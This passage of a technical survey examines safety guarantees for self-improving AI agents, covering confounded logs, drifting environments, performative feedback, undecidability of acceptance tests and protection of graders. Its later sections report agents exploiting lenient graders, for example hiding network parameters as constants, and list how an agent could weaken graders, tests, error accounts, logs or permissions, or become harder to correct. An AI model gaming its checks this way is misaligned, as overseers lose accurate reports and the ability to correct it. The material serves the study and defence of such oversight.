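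Kallus and Zhou's remedy is to assume a limit on how strongly hidden causes influenced past choices. Let $\tilde e$ be the probability of an action given what the records contain, and let $e$ be its probability given also how the action would turn out for that customer. The user chooses a number $\Gamma \ge 1$ and assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

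If $\Gamma = 1$, there are no hidden causes. For a larger $\Gamma$, the method computes each policy's worst-case gain over the baseline across every set of probabilities within the limit, then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case gain. In the example, the true influence of mood corresponds to $\Gamma = 2.33$. At that value, vouchers might succeed only 58% of the time and refunds as much as 86%, so the shop keeps paying refunds. Any $\Gamma$ above 1.11 leads to the same decision.

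Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the new policy is no worse than the baseline except for a sampling error that shrinks as the number of records grows. The proof requires $\Gamma$ to be large enough, and the data can't show whether it is. One way to choose a value is to leave out a factor that the records contain, such as the customer's age, and see how much the estimated odds change. But a hidden factor may matter more than any recorded one. A very large $\Gamma$ is safer, but the method may never find an improvement it can justify. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extend the approach but also rely on an assumed limit.

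An agent's own logs can avoid the problem if the shop saves everything the model reads before each action, including the notes it retrieves from memory, because only that input and chance can have influenced the action. Logs that leave out the notes can be misleading in the same way as the staff's records. The shop could also assign refunds and vouchers at random, as in a clinical trial, but some customers would then get the worse treatment.

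### Gradual change in the environment

The result of a fair test can also go out of date. Suppose a new version led the old one by 10, 8, 6 and 4 points in the last four months. Its average lead is 7 points, so a test on all the data would favour the new version. If the trend continues, the lead will be 2 points next month, zero the month after, and negative from then on.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, therefore test forecasts instead of past averages. Their guarantee compares the new policy with the baseline $h$ periods after the last recorded period $k$:

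$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi, k+h) \ge \rho(\pi_b, k+h)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The algorithm works as follows:

1. It uses importance weights to estimate what each policy would have earned in every past period.
2. It fits a curve to each policy's estimates and extends it into the future.
3. It calculates how uncertain each forecast is by randomly flipping the signs of the curve's past errors and fitting the curve again many times.
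4. It adopts the new policy only if the lower bound of its forecast is above the upper bound of the baseline's.

They compared this safety test with one that ignores change, using a simulated recommender system whose users' interests varied with the seasons. Both tests were meant to choose a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

| Speed of change | Failures when ignoring change | Failures when forecasting | Gain when ignoring change | Gain when forecasting |
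|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| slow | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| medium | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| fast | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The test that does not account for change failed most often when change was slow. Faster change made the rewards vary more, which widened the confidence intervals, so the test kept the baseline more often. Forecasting kept the failure rate close to the target, though slightly above it at the two higher speeds, but it gave a smaller gain when nothing changed.

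The method assumes that each policy's performance changes smoothly over time. A sudden change, such as an outside service renaming a field overnight, breaks that assumption. The importance weights again require that the old policy sometimes tried each action. The theorem about the forecast intervals holds exactly only in the limit of infinite data.

### When deployment changes the data

Chandak and colleagues also assume that the agent's own actions don't cause the change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study cases where they do. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once the bank has deployed a model with parameters $\theta$. The bank then retrains on those data:

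$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error on a case $z$. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how strongly a change in the model changes the data. Let $L$ measure how much changed data can shift the best-fitting model, which depends on the shape of the error function. If that function is smooth and curves upwards everywhere, each retraining multiplies the distance to a stable model by at most $\varepsilon L$. Retraining therefore settles if $\varepsilon L < 1$. At a stable model, training on the data it produces returns the same model.

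A model can settle and still be worse than the baseline. Suppose the bank makes one prediction for all its customers, and the actual default rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate. The baseline predicts 0%. With squared error, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so retraining settles:

| Model | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults after deployment | Error on its training data | Error after deployment |
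|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 10% | – | 0.100 |
| First retraining | 10% | 15% | 0.090 | 0.130 |
| Second retraining | 15% | 17.5% | 0.128 | 0.145 |
| Third retraining | 17.5% | 18.8% | 0.144 | 0.153 |
| Stable model | 20% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.160 |

On the data available at the time, each new model has a smaller error than its predecessor (0.090 against 0.100, then 0.128 against 0.130), so each would pass a test on past data. After deployment, each has a larger error than its predecessor, and the share of customers who default has doubled by the end. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models lie close to the best possible one when the effect of deployment is weak, but such models may still be worse than the baseline.

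If the effect is stronger, retraining may never settle. When deployment adds 1.2 times the predicted rate instead of half, the predictions climb from 10% to 22%, 36% and 54%. In another example from the paper, people always do the opposite of what the model predicts, so the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever with each retraining. Choosing at random among several models can avoid this. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), such a mixture can be stable without any restriction on how deployment changes the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the same notion of a stable mixture and gives recommender systems and traffic prediction as examples of settings where models learn from data that earlier models influenced. But a stable mixture can also do worse than the baseline.

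A staged release would reveal the bank's problem, because the customers who got the new model's interest rates would default more often. A staged release works less well if the effect depends on how widely a version is used. If the refund agent becomes more lenient for 5% of customers, fraudsters may not notice until after the full release, when the test is over.

### When the agent produces its own data and grades

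A self-improving agent can influence all of its feedback at once, because it may choose its own practice tasks, write its own tests and judge the results. Sengupta lists well-known guarantees that assume something stays outside the learner's influence:

| Guarantee | What the learner must not influence |
|---|---|
| An agent forgets little as it learns new tasks | the sequence of tasks |
| Learning from preferences converges | the rule that decides which answer wins |
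| An agent's estimate of which actions helped is correct on average | how the environment responds |
| A new policy is probably no worse than the baseline | how the environment responds |
| A library of reusable programs is as compact as possible | the programs it draws on |

If such an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, but the conclusion may still be true. As Sengupta notes, a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues shows that a feedback loop can settle if each change has a small enough effect.

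Sengupta's system, SEA, keeps the language model fixed and accepts changes to everything else only if they pass tests called *gates*. For a harness edit, it runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the average gain. It then subtracts $\varepsilon W$, where $W$ measures how far apart the two versions' rewards are, to allow for the edit's effect on future data. If the baseline's scores show a trend, it lowers the bound further. It adopts the edit if the final bound is above a small negative tolerance. Other gates rerun earlier tasks to detect forgetting, or reject updates to the agent's reward model that move too far from a fixed reference. In the coding experiments, that reference was a set of neutral scores, not human judgments, so it limited drift without tying the rewards to what people wanted.

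A weakness of the correction for future data is its dependence on $\varepsilon$, which largely decides what the gate accepts. $W$ is always at least as large as the measured gain, so $\varepsilon = 0.2$ removes at least a fifth of any gain and $\varepsilon = 1$ removes all of it. No known method can estimate $\varepsilon$ reliably while the agent runs, and Sengupta sets it by hand. The tolerance also lets small losses through, which can add up over many edits. Sengupta says it is an open question whether the guarantees hold when the agent produces its own data.

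The experiments don't settle the question either. Sengupta tested SEA on 52 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 51 of them from two software projects. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 29 tasks without SEA's methods and 34 with the full system. With GLM 5.2, it solved 24 and 28. The full system ran without the gate for harness edits, and each result comes from a single run.

Sengupta attributes the gains of five and four tasks to SEA's methods. But another run with GPT-5.5 used only the gate for harness edits, and the gate accepted none, so the agent was the same one that had solved 29 tasks. This time it solved 36. That difference of seven tasks is due to chance and is larger than either gain.

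## What no automatic acceptance test can promise

Even if the refund agent's feedback were perfect, so that the shop knew exactly what counts as good work without estimating it from a sample, acceptance tests would still have a limit. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic test that always reaches a decision can accept every true improvement and reject every other candidate. The theorem assumes that a candidate can be any program and run for any length of time.

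### A candidate that defeats the test

The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program $p$ has $J(p) = 1$ if it eventually outputs 1, and $J(p) = 0$ if it outputs anything else or runs forever. Let the incumbent $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so $J(p) = 0$. For any test, we can then write a candidate $q$ that works as follows:

1. It obtains a copy of its own code.
2. It runs the test on $p$ and itself to find out whether the test would accept it.
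3. If the test accepts, $q$ outputs 0. If the test rejects, $q$ outputs 1.

If the test accepts $q$, then $J(q) = 0$ and the test has made a false acceptance. If the test rejects $q$, then $J(q) = 1$ and the test has missed a true improvement. The test always stops, so one of these errors must occur. A standard theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program that can carry out step 1 exists. Programs that print their own text are a familiar example.

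Adding randomness to the test doesn't avoid the theorem. If a test flips coins and errs at most a third of the time, a slower program could work through every possible sequence of flips and take the more likely decision. That program would be a test that uses no randomness and is always right, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the test secret may stop an agent from writing $q$, but $q$ still exists, and the agent learns something about the test from each acceptance or rejection. The theorem doesn't cover tests that consult a person, though this doesn't show that people would do better.

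Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. They also prove that no procedure can reliably do the easier task of picking a true improvement from a list of candidates. Any procedure that always stops will either fail to return an improvement from some list that contains one or sometimes return a candidate that is no better.

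A test can still be safe by rejecting every change, or avoid missing any improvement by accepting every change. The theorem rules out only a test that is both safe and never misses an improvement, so it limits how much progress an agent can make under a guarantee.

### What time limits restore

Moser and colleagues show that both properties are possible again with a finite list of candidates and a limit on running time. The procedure generates at most $B$ candidates, each within a time limit. It runs the incumbent and every candidate for at most $T$ steps, counts unfinished work as failure, and returns the first candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. If the list contains an improvement, the procedure finds one, and it returns only improvements.

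The candidate $q$ is now harmless. To compute the test's decision, it would have to run the whole test, which takes more than $T$ steps because the test runs candidates for up to $T$ steps. So $q$ can't finish in time, it scores 0, and the test correctly rejects it.

Calculating the exact score of an agent that deals with people also requires a complete model of how they respond, with known probabilities. Nobody has such a model of the shop's customers, so the shop still has to estimate scores from samples and use a statistical certificate.

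### Passing every test and getting worse

The restored guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score while true performance falls. Suppose the original version solves all 20 tasks, but only after the time limit. Each update makes the agent solve one of these tasks within the limit and fail another completely.

| Updates accepted | Solved within the limit (measured score) | Solved after the limit | Never solved | True score |
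|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

After ten updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10 while the true score has fallen from 20 to 10, even though nobody tried to cheat and no program referred to itself.

The stricter acceptance rules wouldn't help. The count of newly broken tasks stays at zero, because each lost task was already a failure on the test. PACE would accept every update too. If the shop draws test tasks at random from the 20, the candidate wins one in 20 and loses none, so it typically reaches the required eight wins after about 160 tasks.

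Something similar could happen to the refund agent if test conversations stop after two minutes but some claims need a ten-minute enquiry with the courier. An edit that skips the enquiry would settle simple claims within the limit but get difficult ones wrong.

The remedy is to repeat the evaluation occasionally with a much longer time limit. If the shop ran a long evaluation after every five updates, it would see that the true score had fallen from 20 to 15 and could restore the baseline. The longer limit must exceed the time the slow solutions take, which the shop may not know. An open question is how fast the true score can fall if the agent adapts to the schedule of long evaluations.

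### Demanding a proof

Another option is to accept a change only with a proof that it helps. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code on this condition. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms about its hardware, its code, its goal and its environment. The search continues until it finds a new program and a proof that

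$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the current code}),$$

where $u$ is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life. The machine then switches. Keeping the current code includes continuing the search, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. In a variant, the sign is $\ge$, and the machine adopts any change that provably doesn't make things worse. If the axioms are true, this avoids a decline in expected reward without any allowance for sampling error.

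By the impossibility theorem, such a test must miss some improvements, and Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many. A computer can go through all possible proofs and list every change that a proof checker would accept, but no computer can list every true improvement. With the simple measure above, a program that outputs 1 improves on $p$ only if $p$ never outputs 1. A complete list of such cases would let us decide whether any program ever outputs 1, which no program can do, so the proof checker's list is incomplete. If it missed only finitely many improvements, a programmer could complete it by adding them by hand, so it must miss infinitely many.

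Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, including those whose proofs would take too long to find. For most agents, the axioms are probably a bigger obstacle. Somebody would have to write axioms about how the refund agent's customers behave, and if those were false, the proof wouldn't guarantee anything. Wu, Yin and colleagues replaced the proof with a statistical certificate because complex learning systems rarely come with the model a proof needs.

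### When an agent can represent too much

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a limit that comes from data instead of computation. In one of its examples, an agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever it predicts that this will help. A polynomial of degree $d$ can reproduce any labelling of $d+1$ different numbers. If 40 numbers have random labels, a polynomial of degree 39 can classify all of them correctly and still be right only half the time on new ones.

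The *VC dimension* of a family of predictors, a common measure of its capacity, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For some families, learning theory guarantees that a fixed number of examples is enough to find a nearly optimal predictor, however the tasks are distributed. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all the predictors it could reach by modifying itself has a bounded VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough, because an endless series of families that each contain one predictor, and so have a VC dimension of 0, can together include every possible labelling.

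Their acceptance rule therefore has two conditions. The candidate must belong to a family whose capacity stays below a fixed limit, and its measured error rate $\hat{R}$ must satisfy

$$\hat{R}(\text{candidate}) \le \hat{R}(\text{incumbent}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the maximum gap between the measured and true error rates of any predictor in the family, and $\tau$ is the required true improvement. The rule deducts $\varepsilon$ twice because both measurements may be wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the measured error rate must fall by 11 percentage points to guarantee a true fall of one point. An agent that starts with an error rate of 30% can then have at most 30 changes accepted.

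Wang and colleagues call this the Two-Gate rule. Cai and colleagues use the same name for a different rule, which has no capacity limit.

The capacity rule lets the agent reuse one validation set for any number of changes, because $\varepsilon$ covers the whole family at once. Somebody must fix the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation data. But a large family needs a lot of data. Suppose an agent may change only its prompt, which has 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. This limits the capacity, but there are still $10^{5000}$ possible prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring all of them to within five points with 95% confidence takes about 2.3 million tasks.

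Testing each candidate on fresh tasks avoids this problem, because once a candidate is fixed, its score on those tasks is a fair estimate, however large the family it came from. Without a capacity limit, the agent may still produce candidates that fit old data better and better but fail every fresh test. With fresh tasks, unlimited capacity is therefore a greater risk to the agent's progress than to its safety.

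### Keeping the test out of the agent's reach

All these acceptance rules assume that the agent can't weaken the test. Suppose one edit makes the refund agent slightly better and also lowers the threshold for future acceptances. The edit passes on its merits, but every later candidate faces a weaker test. Several parts of the system need protection:

| Part | What an agent could do if it could edit it |
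|---|---|
| Grader | make it more lenient |
| Test tasks | read the answers or remove tasks it fails |
| Error accounts | reset the count of tests to get a larger error share |
| Logs | delete records of failures |
| Permissions | give itself access to all of the above |

Error accounting across tests is easy to overlook. Under the scheme of Wu, Yin and colleagues, an agent that reset its count of tests before each one would give every test the 2.5% error share meant for the first. Over 100 independent tests of worthless candidates, the probability of at least one false acceptance could then reach 92%, instead of at most 5%.

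Wu, Yin and colleagues therefore don't let a candidate change the grader, access to the test data, the test's code or the error accounts. Passing the old test doesn't show that a new test is valid, so the new test needs its own argument. Schmidhuber's machine can safely be an exception because it may rewrite its proof searcher only after proving that the rewrite helps. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent could similarly change their rule if every change preserved the capacity limit, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of how to verify the checker itself.

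Several systems from 2026 enforce the separation in software. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) lets a research agent edit its *genome* (prompts, tools, skills and notes) but not its *kernel* (graders, hidden test data, acceptance test and budget). Before grading, the system rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a kernel file. Any other edit must not lower either of two test scores by more than 0.03 or raise the cost above 1.5 times the incumbent's. A person reviews any gain of more than 0.3, since such a large jump may indicate a fault in the grader.

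This gate evaluated one change the system had written for itself, a set of four lessons from earlier work. The change raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but it doubled the cost, so the gate rejected it. The system therefore avoided getting worse only because it never changed, and all its discoveries came from its original version.

Other systems restrict what the agent can see. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), the grader runs in a separate container. The agent receives validation scores while it works, but the final test runs only once and gives it no feedback. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* lets an agent edit nearly all of its harness but adds the reference answers and grading tests only after the agent finishes a task. This protects the measurement, but the system doesn't use scores to decide which edits to keep. The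 harness that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for itself was worse than the 49-line program it started from. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* also recommends that no edit give an agent wider access to files or networks than it had before.

A protected grader can still have flaws that agents exploit. Ganesan's agents exploited lenient graders four times, usually within one round. In one task, they had to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers. One agent reported a network with a single parameter after moving four others into the program code as constants. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) describes an earlier version of its system that found a defect in a spreadsheet benchmark's grader and wrote a skill to exploit it. Isolating the grader didn't prevent this because the agent only had to find out what the grader rewarded.

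It sometimes makes sense to let an agent repair its grader, as long as something else stays fixed. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to pack circles into a square. Its local grader didn't check whether circles overlapped or stuck out, so the agent reached a local score of 35.5 with a solution whose true score was 0. An outside grader that the agent couldn't edit revealed the mismatch. The agent added the missing checks, later exploited a tolerance that was too loose, and then corrected that too. The system accepted each repair only if it brought the local grader closer to the outside one on the recorded mismatches. Both graders eventually gave the agent's best solution a score of 2.636, matching the best known result.

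A protected test may also miss a loss that matters only later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a self-modifying agent can keep performing well while becoming harder to correct. For example, an edit could make the refund agent give less weight to staff corrections without changing its success rate. The shop would notice only when it next tried to change the agent's behaviour, unless its acceptance test also checked whether the agent followed corrections.

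### Do worst-case theorems matter for ordinary agents?

For any test, the candidate that defeats it contains a copy of the test and is built to do the opposite of what the test predicts. Ordinary edits to a prompt don't do that, and most test suites already have time limits. Schmidhuber similarly notes that Rice's theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. Some improvements are easy to prove, such as a subroutine that does the same work in half the time. Moser and colleagues say their theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful tests for restricted settings.

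This objection seems right about the impossibility theorem. The shop will probably run out of test tasks long before it meets a candidate like $q$. But the objection is much weaker against the example with 20 tasks, which needs only a time limit and some slow but correct work. Ganesan's experiments also show that an agent can exploit the test without having a copy of it. It can learn what the test rewards from scores, comments or earlier decisions.

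The capacity theorem is harder to judge because, as Wang and colleagues concede, modern neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case bounds predict. They reply that a fixed network with high capacity may do well, but a self-modifying agent can keep adding capacity until no general guarantee is left. Without that guarantee, the agent may still succeed on new tasks, but the shop can find out only by testing it on them.
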